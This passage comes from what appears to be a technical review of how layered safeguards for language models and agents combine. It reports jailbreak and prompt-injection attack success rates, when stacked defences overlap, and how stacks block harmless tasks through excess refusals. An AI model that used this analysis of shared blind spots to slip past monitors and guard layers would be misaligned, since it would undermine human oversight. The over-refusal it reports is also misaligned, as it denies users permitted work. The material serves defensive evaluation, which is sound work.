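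A layer can block many attacks and still add little protection. On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those attacks would have failed anyway, and its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model.

The guard model was much more effective, blocking 786 of the 800 prompts on Vicuna. In the separate attacks, its correlations with the other layers were between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values are only weak evidence that it fails on different goals from the other layers, because it failed too rarely to show a clear pattern. It was weaker against the AI attacker that rewrote its own prompts. That attacker succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the original search, even though it tried about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts.

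### Estimates for the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the assembled stack of seven layers. On Vicuna, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.0% against the guard model alone, a difference too small to interpret. They therefore also tested the other six layers together. The attack success rate was 57.3%, somewhat lower than the 64.7% for the strongest of the six alone.

Their estimate from the separate tests was 0.473, the share of goals on which all six layers had failed. They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers and conclude that developers should not combine measurements of single layers into an estimate for a stack.

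Randomness in the search could also explain it. An attacker may be able to achieve a goal against every layer but fail in one of the six runs by chance, and the estimate then leaves that goal out. The same thing would happen without any safeguards. Two undefended runs that each succeed on 0.74 of goals, with a correlation of 0.620, would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.667.

Given the variation between goals that Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated, six undefended runs would all succeed on roughly 47% of goals. Their estimate for the six-layer stack is almost the same, so the gap is poor evidence that the layers interfered with one another.

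The Bliss prediction for these six layers is about 0.64, so it also differs from the 0.473. The assembled stack did slightly better than this prediction, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because the calculation divides by the undefended rate five times and so magnifies any error in that rate.

The results for false refusals are much stronger evidence of interference. The assembled seven-layer stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including all 60 that at least one layer refused alone and 23 that no layer refused alone. Nobody had optimised these prompts, and the gap of 23 was the same in all three replicates, so randomness in the attack search can't explain it.

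Alotaibi and Ahmed trace the extra refusals to the two layers that change what the model generates. The system prompt made Vicuna more inclined to refuse, and the other layer then took a majority vote over answers to altered prompts. Together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On another set of 400 prompts, the stack refused 398 (99.5%), compared with an estimate of about 90%.

Harmless requests vary in difficulty too. If the seven layers had refused independently at their measured rates, together they would have refused 81% of the 100 prompts, but their separate refusals covered only 60%. They overlap partly because Vicuna refuses 8% of the prompts even without safeguards, and every layer inherits those refusals. In this stack, the additional refusals outweighed the benefit of that overlap.

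### Rules and AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied five layers that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The test set contained 560 actions that should be blocked, such as destructive commands and attempts to expose credentials. One layer used 174 fixed rules to find patterns in an action's text. The other four were AI judges, one based on GPT-5.5 and three on Claude models.

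All the layers saw the same actions, and no attacker adapted to them, so the results show whether layers miss the same actions but not how well they would withstand an attacker trying to get past all of them. Every action counts as harmful if nothing blocks it, so the undefended rate is 1 and the Bliss prediction is the product of the miss rates.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Bliss prediction | Missed by both |
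|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

These figures count an action as caught if a layer refers it to a human. The second judge caught only about half of the actions that the first missed, even though it caught almost 90% of actions overall. The rules caught most of the actions that the judge missed, though they were slightly less accurate than the second judge.

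Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang tested a DeepSeek-based judge on part of the data, and it overlapped with the GPT-5.5 and Claude judges about as much as the Claude judges overlapped with one another.

Yang found no detectable correlation between the rules and any of the four original judges but could not establish independence. The test for independence, set in advance, required the odds ratio between the two layers' misses to lie between 0.5 and 2. No pair met this requirement after correction for multiple tests, mostly because there were too few joint misses to estimate the ratio precisely.

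The layers were also less independent on 558 pieces of risky code collected by another team. Every layer missed most cases, and each pairing of rules with a judge missed markedly more than the Bliss model predicts. Cases that were hard for every layer accounted for most of the extra misses.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate. Let g be the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If n independent layers each miss a share g, together they miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured rate gives

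n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

Yang calls n the number of multiplication-equivalent layers, which is 2 for a pair that matches the Bliss prediction. In the table, n is 1.32 for the two judges (95% interval 1.16 to 1.49) and 2.06 for the rules with a judge (95% interval 1.72 to 2.48). Across all the pairs, n ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 for two judges and from 1.80 to 2.13 for the rules with one judge. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, n was only 1.65 for all four judges together.

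The lowest possible value, which Yang calls the floor, is not always 1. A pair cannot miss more than its stronger layer misses alone, so the floor is

ln(lowest separate miss rate) / ln(g).

The floor is 1 if both layers miss the same share of attacks, and 1.62 if one misses 50% and the other 5%. In the second case, a value of 1.62 means the weaker layer adds nothing, even though it may sound like a useful combination.

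Yang therefore also reports where each result falls between the floor and the actual number of layers. This score is 0 when a pair does only as well as its best single layer and 1 when it matches the Bliss prediction. The coefficient r that Bliss proposed in 1939 is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the two scales differ in between because Yang's is logarithmic.

The count measures how layers overlap, not how well they protect a system. Yang tested an additional set of rules for cloud computing, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. On the data with most of the newly caught actions, the judges had already caught all of those actions, so no pair's joint misses changed. Yet the count for the rules and the GPT-5.5 judge fell from 1.96 to 1.71 layers on those data. Improving the rules made the pair look less independent because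 the rules improved only on actions that were easy for the judge.

A layer's accuracy alone was therefore a poor guide to its value in a stack. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted how many more actions the group would catch with either the rules or the remaining judge added. With referrals counted as misses, the rules caught 86 more actions across the four groups, while the remaining judge caught 22 more.

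### The share due to difficulty

Yang also tried to measure how much of the overlap between judges came from difficulty. For each pair of judges, an action's difficulty score was the share of the other layers that missed it. The score excludes the pair because otherwise the misses to be explained would also define the difficulty.

The answer depended on which other layers contributed to the score and on how Yang counted referrals to a human:

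| Layers used to measure difficulty | Referrals count as catches | Referrals count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

Adding the rules lowered the estimate because their misses are only weak evidence of which actions are hard for a judge. But using only judges can also distort the score. If all the judges share a blind spot, perhaps because of similar training, the score counts actions in that blind spot as inherently difficult, even though the weakness is in the judges.

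The score is also coarse, because two judges can sort actions into only three groups, depending on whether neither, one or both missed them. Actions within a group still vary in difficulty, and the calculation attributes any overlap this causes to something other than difficulty. Yang concludes that the data can't show how much of the overlap is due to difficulty, and that the remaining overlap doesn't prove that the judges share a mechanism.

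The 71% that Alotaibi and Ahmed report relies on a different measure of difficulty, based on how readily the undefended model gives a harmful answer. It doesn't directly measure how hard an attack is for a classifier to recognise. Neither percentage is a general estimate of how much shared difficulty contributes to failures in safety stacks.

### Independence overall and given difficulty

A developer can therefore test for two kinds of independence. Marginal independence is the ordinary Bliss reference, which multiplies the layers' overall miss rates. For independence given difficulty, the developer multiplies the layers' miss rates within each group of similarly difficult attacks, then averages the products across groups.

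The two references can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose easy and hard attacks are again equally common, each filter misses 30% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and the pair misses 27% of all attacks.

| Reference | Expected share missed by both | Measured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal independence (Bliss) | 0.25 | 0.27 | Antagonism |
| Independence given difficulty | 0.29 | 0.27 | Synergy |

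Littlewood and colleagues give a formula that reconciles these results. The share of attacks missed by both layers is the Bliss product, plus the covariance between the layers' miss rates across groups, plus the average covariance within groups. Here that gives 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.27. Within each group, the filters tend to miss different attacks, but this effect is too small to offset the effect of some groups being harder for both filters.

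Marginal independence is the relevant reference for a safety case that multiplies failure rates. An attack that gets past both layers does the same harm whether or not they failed because it was hard, so a developer shouldn't subtract the effect of difficulty from the risk. Independence given difficulty is a more useful reference for choosing layers, because comparing against it shows whether two layers share weaknesses beyond those common to all of them.

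Measuring miss rates separately for easy and hard attacks also helps when the mix of attacks changes. In the original example, each filter misses 10% of easy attacks and 90% of hard ones. Suppose that only a tenth of real attacks are hard. Each filter would then miss 18%, and the pair would miss 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 9%, while Bliss would predict 3.2%. The correlation would fall from 0.64 on the equal mix to 0.39 on the new one, so a developer who reused the old correlation would get the wrong miss rate for the pair. The developer could still use the miss rates within each group, provided that the new attacks resemble the old ones of the same difficulty.

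The result depends on how finely the developer groups the attacks. Littlewood and colleagues expect difficulty to vary within groups as well, so they treat the grouped prediction as an upper limit on the reliability a developer can claim for the pair. The true joint failure rate will usually be higher than predicted.

At the other extreme, each attack can be its own group. If a layer always gives the same verdict on the same attack, its miss rate for that attack is either 0 or 1. The predicted miss rate for the pair is then the share of attacks that both layers miss when tested separately, as in Palmer and Sorger's model of independent drug action. If the assembled pair misses a different share of the same attacks, shared difficulty cannot explain the difference.

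## Scoring the results and detecting interference

Results for individual attacks show interference most directly, but published studies usually report only attack success rates. These rates are enough to score a pair of safeguards under most reference models, and they sometimes reveal interference too.

### Scoring published pairs

Luo and Han tested defences alone and together against five jailbreak attacks on two models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They report the average percentage by which each defence reduced attack success, but they don't compare the pairs with a reference model. We calculated the predictions below from their averages.

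The first pair in the table, PromptGuard and a perplexity filter, screens prompts. The perplexity filter blocks improbable text, such as the strings of odd characters that some automated attacks add to a request. The second pair, Llama Guard and WildGuard, screens the model's answers. The third pair changes the prompt without blocking anything. It consists of a self-reminder, which tells the model to answer responsibly, and an in-context defence, which adds ten examples of refused requests.

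| Pair | Each layer alone | Best single layer | Bliss | Additivity | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and PromptGuard | 19.2%, 54.0% | 54.0% | 62.8% | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard | 67.0%, 70.8% | 70.8% | 90.4% | 137.8% (impossible) | 83.7% |
| Self-reminder, then examples | 18.1%, 12.1% | 18.1% | 28.0% | 30.2% | 21.9% |
| Examples, then self-reminder | 12.1%, 18.1% | 18.1% | 28.0% | 30.2% | 30.5% |

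These figures are reductions, so higher is better. The combined reduction from the two input filters is higher than that of the best single layer and the Bliss independence prediction, but lower than the additive prediction. The combined reduction from the two output filters is higher only than that of the best single layer.

For the prompt changes, the result depends on their order. With the self-reminder first, the pair beats only the best-single-layer prediction. With the examples first, it beats all three predictions, though it exceeds additivity by just 0.3 points. The table omits the logistic model because that model requires actual success rates, not average reductions.

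### Averages and single attempts

These Bliss predictions multiply averages, which hide how well each layer stops particular attacks. Llama Guard and WildGuard are both weak against SequentialBreak, an attack that hides a harmful prompt in a chain of others. It succeeded on 97% of goals against Llama Guard and on at least 60% against WildGuard. Multiplying their averages therefore makes the prediction too optimistic, for the same reason that shared difficulty does.

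The perplexity filter and PromptGuard have the opposite pattern. The filter stops almost no attacks except DSN, which often gets past PromptGuard. PromptGuard stops every attempt at two attacks that the filter doesn't affect.

A better calculation applies Bliss to each attack on each model, then averages the ten predictions. Luo and Han's detailed results make this possible.

| Pair | Bliss from averages | Bliss attack by attack | Measured |
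|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and PromptGuard | 62.8% | 67.3% | 69.6% |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard (input filters) | 90.8% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard (output filters) | 90.4% | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| WildGuard and GuardReasoner (output filters) | 90.4% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| Self-reminder, then examples | 28.0% | 19.6% | 21.9% |
| Examples, then self-reminder | 28.0% | 19.6% | 30.5% |

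Three verdicts change. The pair of PromptGuard and WildGuard, which showed mild Bliss antagonism on averages, now shows synergy, as does the self-reminder followed by the examples. The pair of Llama Guard and WildGuard now matches Bliss almost exactly. Only the pair of WildGuard and GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it decides, remains antagonistic.

Luo and Han count a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds, and they allow 5 to 80 attempts per goal, depending on the attack. Applying Bliss to results counted this way can make independent layers look synergistic, so the new verdicts may also be wrong.

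Two of the attacks, Adaptive and Refusal Suppression, repeat one fixed prompt for each goal. Luo and Han also report the average success rate of a single attempt for these attacks, which covers 4,000 attempts per configuration across both models. Without defences, 3,423 attempts succeeded. Llama Guard alone let through 59, and WildGuard alone let through 209. The pair let through 27, whereas Bliss predicts 59 × 209 / 3,423, or fewer than four.

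On single attempts, Llama Guard and WildGuard are clearly antagonistic under Bliss. The comparison covers only two of the five attacks, and repeated attempts at the same goal are not independent evidence. Even so, a developer who multiplied the two failure rates for these attacks would underestimate the risk about sevenfold. WildGuard is still worth adding because it stops more than half of the attempts that get past Llama Guard.

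### Limits for layers that can only block

Bliss antagonism doesn't show that Llama Guard and WildGuard interfere with each other, because they may both tend to misjudge the same answers. A stricter test is whether any overlap in the errors of two separate layers could explain the result.

Suppose that two layers can only block attacks and that each gives the same verdict in the pair as it does alone. Of the attacks that beat the undefended model, the first layer blocks a share p00 − p10 and the second blocks p00 − p01. The pair blocks every attack that either layer would block. It must therefore block at least as many as the stronger layer. It can block at most the sum of the two shares, which happens when the layers never block the same attack. In terms of attack success, this gives

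max(0, p10 + p01 − p00) ≤ p11 ≤ min(p10, p01).

Statisticians call limits of this kind Fréchet bounds. The upper limit is the best-single-layer prediction, and the lower limit is the additive prediction, or zero if that is negative. The Bliss independence prediction always falls between them.

In the earlier example, 80% of attacks succeed with no protection, 60% with layer A and 50% with layer B. If the layers don't interfere, the pair should let through between 30% and 50%. If it let through only 20%, at least 10% of the attacks would have got past each layer alone but not past the pair. If it let through 55%, at least 5% of the attacks would have got past the pair even though layer B alone stops them, which is a crossover interaction. Either result would show interference, whichever reference model the developer prefers.

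A result inside the limits doesn't rule out interference. In the example of refusal training and an output classifier, the limits are 0 and 0.40, and the measured rate is 0.15. Suppose that each layer, used alone, stops the same 400 of the 800 attacks that work on the undefended model. Without interference, the other 400 should get past the pair. Since only 150 do, the pair must stop 250 attacks that neither layer stops alone. The four rates would be unchanged, so this interference would show up only in the results for individual attacks.

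When the lower limit is above zero, the range between the limits is as wide as the weaker layer's own effect. The test is therefore most sensitive when one layer has little effect by itself. If two layers each stop more than half of the attacks, the lower limit is zero, and the test cannot detect interference that helps.

The limits also depend on how the developer runs the test:

- All four configurations must face the same attacks, with one attempt each and the same scoring.
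- Neither layer may rewrite a prompt or change an answer. Refusal training does change answers, so a result outside the limits could mean that the classifier finds the tuned model's answers easier or harder to judge.
- The model's answers may vary from run to run. This doesn't move the limits, but it adds chance error, so a rate slightly outside them proves little.

### Why repeated attempts break the lower limit

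Suppose an attacker tries two prompts for every goal, and both work on the undefended model. One filter blocks the first prompt and the other blocks the second. The attacker achieves every goal against either filter alone, using the remaining prompt, but achieves none against both together. The measured rate is then zero, below the lower limit of 100%, even though neither filter affects the other. The upper limit still holds for fixed prompts, because any prompt that gets past both filters would also get past either one alone.

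Luo and Han report results for ReNeLLM, an attack that uses a language model to reword a request and makes up to 80 attempts per goal. On Vicuna, it achieved 91% of goals with no defence, 94% against the perplexity filter, 94% against PromptGuard and 86% against both. The lower limit with both defences would be 94 + 94 − 91 = 97%.

Both filters can only block, so interference is an unlikely explanation. They probably stopped different rewordings. ReNeLLM also writes new prompts in every test, which may be why each filter alone appears to make the attack slightly more successful. Counting single runs of the attack doesn't solve the problem, because each run can include 20 attempts.

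### Results outside the limits

The Adaptive attack repeats one fixed prompt per goal, so it is a fair test of the self-reminder and the in-context examples. Against GPT-3.5, 92.7% of single attempts succeeded with no defence, 80.4% with the self-reminder and 86.7% with the examples. If the two defences acted like separate filters, between 74.3% and 80.4% of attempts should succeed with both in place.

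The measured rate was 37.9% with the self-reminder first and 2.9% with the examples first. In the second case, the pair stopped at least 71% of the attempts that would have got past each defence alone. This is interference in the developer's favour. It isn't surprising, because both defences change the text the model reads, but no reference model based on the separate rates would have predicted its size.

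The effect was much weaker on Vicuna, where the limits were 62.7% and 67.8%. The measured rates were 62.9% with the self-reminder first and 51.0% with the examples first.

The more protective order, with the examples first, also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests more. On three other models, Luo and Han found that quality fell by 13.9% on average with this order, compared with 9.7% with the self-reminder first. Used alone, the examples lowered quality by 1.5% and the self-reminder by 6.7%.

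Prompt changes may also affect a filter on the model's answers. Adding the self-reminder to Llama Guard and WildGuard left the average reduction in attack success at 83.7%. However, the Adaptive attack on Vicuna achieved 10 of 100 goals, up from 4. Ten is above the upper limit, although with so few successes the rise could be chance. Luo and Han acknowledge that their method, which chooses the best defences for each stage separately, finds the best overall stack only if the stages are independent.

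A result outside the limits can also come from a mistake in the experiment. PromptGuard and another input filter, GPT-OSS-safeguard, together stopped every attempt of the Adaptive attack. When Luo and Han added Llama Guard and WildGuard to check the answers, the attack achieved 3 of 100 goals on each model. All four filters can only block, and the attack's prompts don't change, so adding filters should not have let any attempt through. An unnoticed difference between the two tests seems a more likely cause than interference.

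### A stack that stops harmless work

The same limits apply to harmless tasks, with completed tasks in place of successful attacks. The data come from the *DefenseComposer* study by Chen and colleagues. It tested 13 defences for AI agents in 66 configurations: no defence, each defence alone, 27 pairs, 20 groups of three and five groups of four. It tested every configuration on the same 40 harmless tasks and 240 attacked runs.

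The stack that cut the agent's completion of harmless tasks to 5% has four parts. One adds markers to untrusted text, one neutralises suspicious text, one checks the agent's proposed actions, and one removes text that looks like a command. With each part used alone, the agent completed 67.5%, 72.5%, 57.5% and 72.5% of tasks respectively, compared with 80% with no defence. The separate losses add up to 50 points, so with the full stack the agent should have completed at least 30% of tasks, or 12 of the 40, but it completed only two.

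At least ten tasks must therefore have failed because of the combination, assuming no defence helps with a task and results are repeatable. To find the actual number, three of the researchers compared each of the 38 failures with runs of the same task under single defences and smaller stacks.

| Cause of failure | Tasks |
|---|---|
| One defence causes the same failure alone | 6 |
| The failure appears only when the defences' restrictions combine | 18 |
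| One defence changes or removes information that another uses | 12 |
| Unclear | 2 |

By this count, interactions caused 30 of the 38 failures. The limits alone would have shown only a third of them.

Two of the four defences provide some clear examples of interference. The command remover skips any text shorter than eight characters, and the marker is eight characters long. In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. Marking made the title long enough for the command remover to process, and it deleted "Help" as an instruction. The agent then wrote only "me". With the order of the two defences reversed, the agent copied the title correctly in all four attempts. In another task, the marker became part of a file's identification number, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist.

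As a pair, these two defences completed 20% of harmless tasks. The lower limit was 60%.

Chen and colleagues repaired the full stack by recording where each piece of cleaned text came from. Completion of harmless tasks rose from 5% to 35%, just above the lower limit, and attack success stayed at zero. A second repair, in a stack that rewrites text, kept the user's original request alongside the rewritten version. Completion rose from 32.5% to 40%, and attack success fell from 0.4% to zero. The repairs made the stacks more useful without weakening protection, because much of the lost work came from faults in how the defences passed on information.

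The researchers turned their repairs into 11 rules and gave them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which applied them to six pairs of defences that the rules were not based on. Completion of harmless tasks rose from 66.7% to 100%, compared with 85.4% when Codex had only the source code. Each pair was tested on only eight harmless tasks, so these percentages are imprecise.

The broken stack's perfect record also depended on which attacks were used. When the researchers wrote attacks aimed at the whole stack, 8% succeeded, the same rate as for a much lighter pair of safeguards that marks the boundaries of outside content and restricts the agent's tools.

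That lighter pair shows helpful interference. The tool restriction alone reduced completion of harmless tasks to 52.5%. Adding the boundary marks raised it to 77.5%, well above the upper limit for layers that can only block, and cut attack success from 4.2% to 0.4%.

Interference can also come from a simple programming error. When Bhowmik first wrapped four memory defences around one another, one component could no longer reach the agent's memory and failed on every question. The crash made the error obvious, and Bhowmik fixed it before the reported runs. A silent failure, such as the extra refusals in the seven-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, can look like a valid result.

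### The same defences on different models

Interference can depend on the model as well as the layers. Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the stack that left Gemini completing 5% of harmless tasks, Qwen-Max completed 47.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 50%. The lighter pair, however, reduced completion by 15 points on each of those two models, compared with 2.5 points on Gemini.

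*NRT-Bench* gives all four attack success rates for two defences on two models. The defences are a set of ten guardrails and a safety adviser, an AI agent that reviews the decisions of the agents running the simulated control room. The rates below are for attacks that begin while the plant is running normally.

| Attack success | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defence | 26.4% | 38.2% |
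| Guardrails only | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Adviser only | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Both, predicted by Bliss | 14.3% | 29.0% |
| Both, limits for layers that only block | 12.5% to 18.1% | 28.4% to 33.3% |
| Both, measured | 1.4% | 43.1% |

On GPT-5.4-mini, the two defences together do far better than the limits allow. On Claude Haiku 4.5, each defence helps alone, but the two together do worse than no defence.

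Judging from the logs, one reason may be that the adviser runs on the same model as the other agents. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it approved many requests from attackers posing as someone in authority, while on GPT-5.4-mini it vetoed them. One of the ten guardrails is a veto channel for the adviser, so the two defences may also depend on each other by design.

These results are weaker evidence than they look because each configuration had about 72 sessions, and the 1.4% represents a single successful attack. By our calculation, chance could explain both departures from the limits. The Bliss synergy on GPT-5.4-mini has better support. The ratio of measured to predicted attack success there is about 0.10, with a rough 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.8.

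The test also violates the assumptions behind the limits. Each session allowed up to ten messages, and the attacker wrote new messages for each model and adapted them to the responses. Across all settings, attacks succeeded more often against Claude Haiku 4.5 (37.5%) than against GPT-5.4-mini (23.7%). When the researchers replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against both models, attacks succeeded less often against Claude Haiku 4.5 (8.7%) than against GPT-5.4-mini (11.4%). Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from differences in the attacks.

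The guardrails lowered attack success by an average of 6.9 points on GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by an average of 2.1 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 across the settings tested. The increase is small enough to be due to chance.

The replayed sessions also show why a claim about overlap needs a reference model. The researchers replayed them against two more models and describe the four models' failures as "nearly disjoint", because 50 sessions succeeded against at least one model and none succeeded against all four. The number that succeeded against at least one would have been about 55 if the failures were independent and 65 if they did not overlap. The failures overlap slightly more than independence predicts, and they look separate mainly because each model rarely fails.

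### What AI papers mean by synergy and conflict

Researchers who study combined defences use "synergy" and "conflict" to describe several different comparisons, some of which don't involve two layers facing the same attacks.

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, which in effect uses the best-single-layer reference, distinguishes two ways a defence can work. A "safety shift" makes the model refuse more of everything, while "harmfulness discrimination" makes it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Two defences that each cause a safety shift may score well together against attacks only because the model now refuses most requests, and this would show up only in the false refusal rate.

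Chen and colleagues also compare each pair with its stronger member, but separately for attacks and harmless tasks. In 13 pairs that combined a text defence with a control on the agent's actions, attack success was on average 0.5 points lower than with the better single defence, and completion of harmless tasks was 16 points lower. By the best-single-layer reference, these pairs were slightly synergistic against attacks and strongly antagonistic for harmless tasks.

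Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, consider two defences against different risks, such as model theft and training data leaks. They call the defences "aligned" if neither affects the risk the other guards against, if the first makes the second more effective, or if the first already provides the second's protection. Two defences can therefore be aligned without interacting.

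In this framework, two defences conflict if the later one undoes the earlier one's changes or removes something the earlier one relies on. For example, some developers watermark a model by training it to respond in a particular way to a secret trigger. Training the model afterwards to resist manipulated inputs can weaken that response.

Duddu and colleagues predict conflicts from how the defences work, without testing each combination. Their method's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on effective and ineffective combinations, was 90% on eight combinations from earlier research and 86% on 30 new ones. A simpler rule, that defences combine well only if they act at different stages, scored 40% and 36%.

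The same two questions would be useful for a safety stack, even though the tests mostly involved classifiers rather than chatbots. In one of Chen and colleagues' stacks, a defence added a reminder of the user's task to each tool result, and the command remover then deleted every reminder. A developer could have found this problem before running any attacks by asking whether a later layer undoes an earlier one.

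Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, use "synergy" to describe a side effect of a single defence. They compare the risks that the defence was not meant to affect before and after it is added to a model. They call a significant fall in one of these risks synergy and a significant rise conflict. Across 32 defended models, 77.1% of 166 such comparisons showed a significant change, mostly for the worse.

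One defence can therefore reduce risk on one test and count as a conflict on another. In relative terms, one model's risk of revealing private information when asked directly fell by 83% after safety training, but its risk of revealing real email addresses when prompted to complete them rose by 3%. Any significant rise counts as a conflict, even a very small one, and in one case the relative increase was under 1%.

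| Study | Synergy or its equivalent | Conflict or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* | A combination does better than single defences | No separate definition |
| Chen and colleagues | A pair does better than its stronger member | A stack fails on a task that its defences can complete separately |
| Duddu and colleagues | Two defences against different risks both remain effective | The later defence makes the earlier one ineffective |
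| Meng and colleagues | One defence also lowers another risk | One defence raises another risk |

None of these definitions uses Bliss independence, so a finding of synergy in any of the four studies does not justify multiplying the failure rates of two layers in a safety case. The conflicts that Meng and colleagues report still give a developer who adds refusal training to a stack a reason to measure privacy and fairness again afterwards. An ablation study that counts only successful attacks would not measure either.

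## Sample size, grading error and reporting

The choice of reference model also affects how many attacks a developer has to run. In the example of refusal training and an output classifier, the attack success rate is 0.80 with neither layer, 0.40 with either one alone and 0.15 with both. Suppose the developer ran a separate set of 300 attacks on each of the four versions of the system.

On the additive scale, the interaction contrast p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 is 0.15. A rate p measured on n attacks has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of separate samples add up, so the standard error is

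√[(0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.1275) / 300] = 0.051.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.05 to 0.25. It excludes zero, so the antagonism on this scale is clear.

For Bliss independence, the logarithm of the ratio (p11 × p00)/(p10 × p01) is −0.29, and the variance formula used earlier gives a standard error of

√[(0.25 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 5.67) / 300] = 0.17.

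The interval for the ratio itself runs from 0.53 to 1.05. It includes 1, so the same data leave Bliss synergy in doubt.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the developer needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

attacks per version, where d is the effect and V is the sum in round brackets above. For Bliss, this is 7.85 × 8.92 / 0.288², or about 845.

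| Reference model | Estimate | 95% interval, 300 attacks per version | Verdict | Attacks per version for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | Difference of −0.25 | −0.32 to −0.18 | Clear synergy | About 45 |
| Bliss independence | Ratio of 0.75 | 0.53 to 1.05 | Inconclusive | About 845 |
| Logistic model | Odds ratio of 1.59 | 0.93 to 2.71 | Inconclusive | About 820 |
| Additivity | Contrast of 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | Clear antagonism | About 270 |

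VanderWeele and Knol point out that interactions generally take more data to detect than overall effects. Here, about 20 attacks per version would be enough to show that the classifier lowers attack success on the undefended model.

*Studying additive interaction in a healthcare database*, a study of painkillers and heart attacks, recommends calling a result with a very wide interval inconclusive rather than reading it as a sign of no interaction. It also suggests Bayesian analysis, which gives the probability of an interaction in each direction. A developer who started with no leaning either way would put the probability of Bliss synergy here at about 95%, which may be enough for some decisions.

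Another option is to accept more false positives. The 2007 paper *Power for tests of interaction* calculated the power of tests for departures from multiplicative effects. With 300 cases and 600 controls, power was 63% and 75% in two scenarios where the effects were additive. Raising the significance level from 5% to 20% increased power to 84% and 91%. For the Bliss test with 300 attacks per version, the same change would raise power from 39% to 65%. The higher significance level is reasonable if missing an interaction would be worse than investigating one that doesn't exist.

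### The same attacks for every version

The developer can learn more from 300 attacks by running the same ones against all four versions, because an unusually easy or hard set of attacks then shifts all four rates together. If the layers can only block, don't interfere with each other and always give the same verdict on the same attack, the interaction contrast is the share of duplicated attacks, meaning those that each layer would stop on its own. Its standard error is then √(0.15 × 0.85 / 300) = 0.021, less than half the standard error when each version faces a separate set of attacks.

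For the Bliss test, the standard error falls from 0.17 to 0.087. The interval for the ratio narrows to 0.63–0.89, so the synergy is now clear. The developer would need about 220 shared attacks for 80% power, instead of 845 separate ones per version.

The gain is smaller if results vary from run to run. Alotaibi and Ahmed set Vicuna to always choose the most likely next token, yet 6.3% of its responses changed when they ran the same prompts again. When two tokens were almost equally likely, Vicuna's choice depended on how the prompts were grouped for processing.

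Pairing also makes the comparison between a single layer and no defence more precise. In the same study, the layer that follows the majority response to altered prompts lowered attack success from 74% to 65%, and the 95% intervals for the two rates overlapped. When attempts were matched by goal, 43 succeeded only without the layer and 15 only with it. McNemar's test, which uses only these differing results, gave a p-value of 0.0003, whereas a test that ignored the matching would give about 0.01. But the 300 attempts covered only 100 goals, so even the matched test may overstate the evidence.

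The bootstrap described for the Bliss ratio accounts for pairing automatically. If several attacks pursue the same goal, the developer should redraw whole goals. But the bootstrap works poorly when few attacks get past both layers. In some of Yang's stacks, all the layers missed the same action in only 2 of 560 cases. For those stacks, 13.7% of the redrawn samples contained no such cases and so gave no estimate.

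### When almost nothing gets through

On Llama-2, none of 300 attacks got past the seven-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested. They report that they found no successful attack within their search budget, rather than a success rate of zero. If the true success rate were p, the chance that 300 independent attacks would all fail is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%, so the result is compatible with any rate up to about 1%. If repeated attempts at the same goal always gave the same result, the test would amount to 100 independent attempts and the limit would be about 3%.

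The guard model alone let through 4 of 300 attacks (1.3%), and all seven layers together let through none. Chance could explain that difference, so the test can't establish that seven layers are better than one.

The same problem affects any pair of strong layers. Suppose two layers each reduce attack success from 80% to 4%. In 300 attacks on the pair, the developer should expect 12 successes under the best-single-layer reference, 0.6 under Bliss, 0.1 under the logistic model and none under additivity. Zero successes would rule out the best-single-layer prediction but none of the others.

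The developer would need about 4,900 separate attacks per version to detect that this pair lets through twice as many attacks as Bliss predicts. In the original example, about 80 would be enough. The developer can cut the total by 43% by running about 60% of the attacks against the full stack, where successes are rarest and the rate is least certain.

Weakening the stack also makes comparisons possible. Without the guard model, 6.3% of attacks got past the remaining six layers on Llama-2, compared with 5.3% for the strongest of those six used alone. But this result may not apply to the full stack.

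### Showing that layers are independent

A non-significant interaction doesn't establish independence, so a safety case that multiplies failure rates needs an equivalence test. The developer chooses in advance a range of departures from independence that are small enough to ignore, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the interaction lies within that range. The usual choice is a 90% interval, which tests each end of the range at the 5% level.

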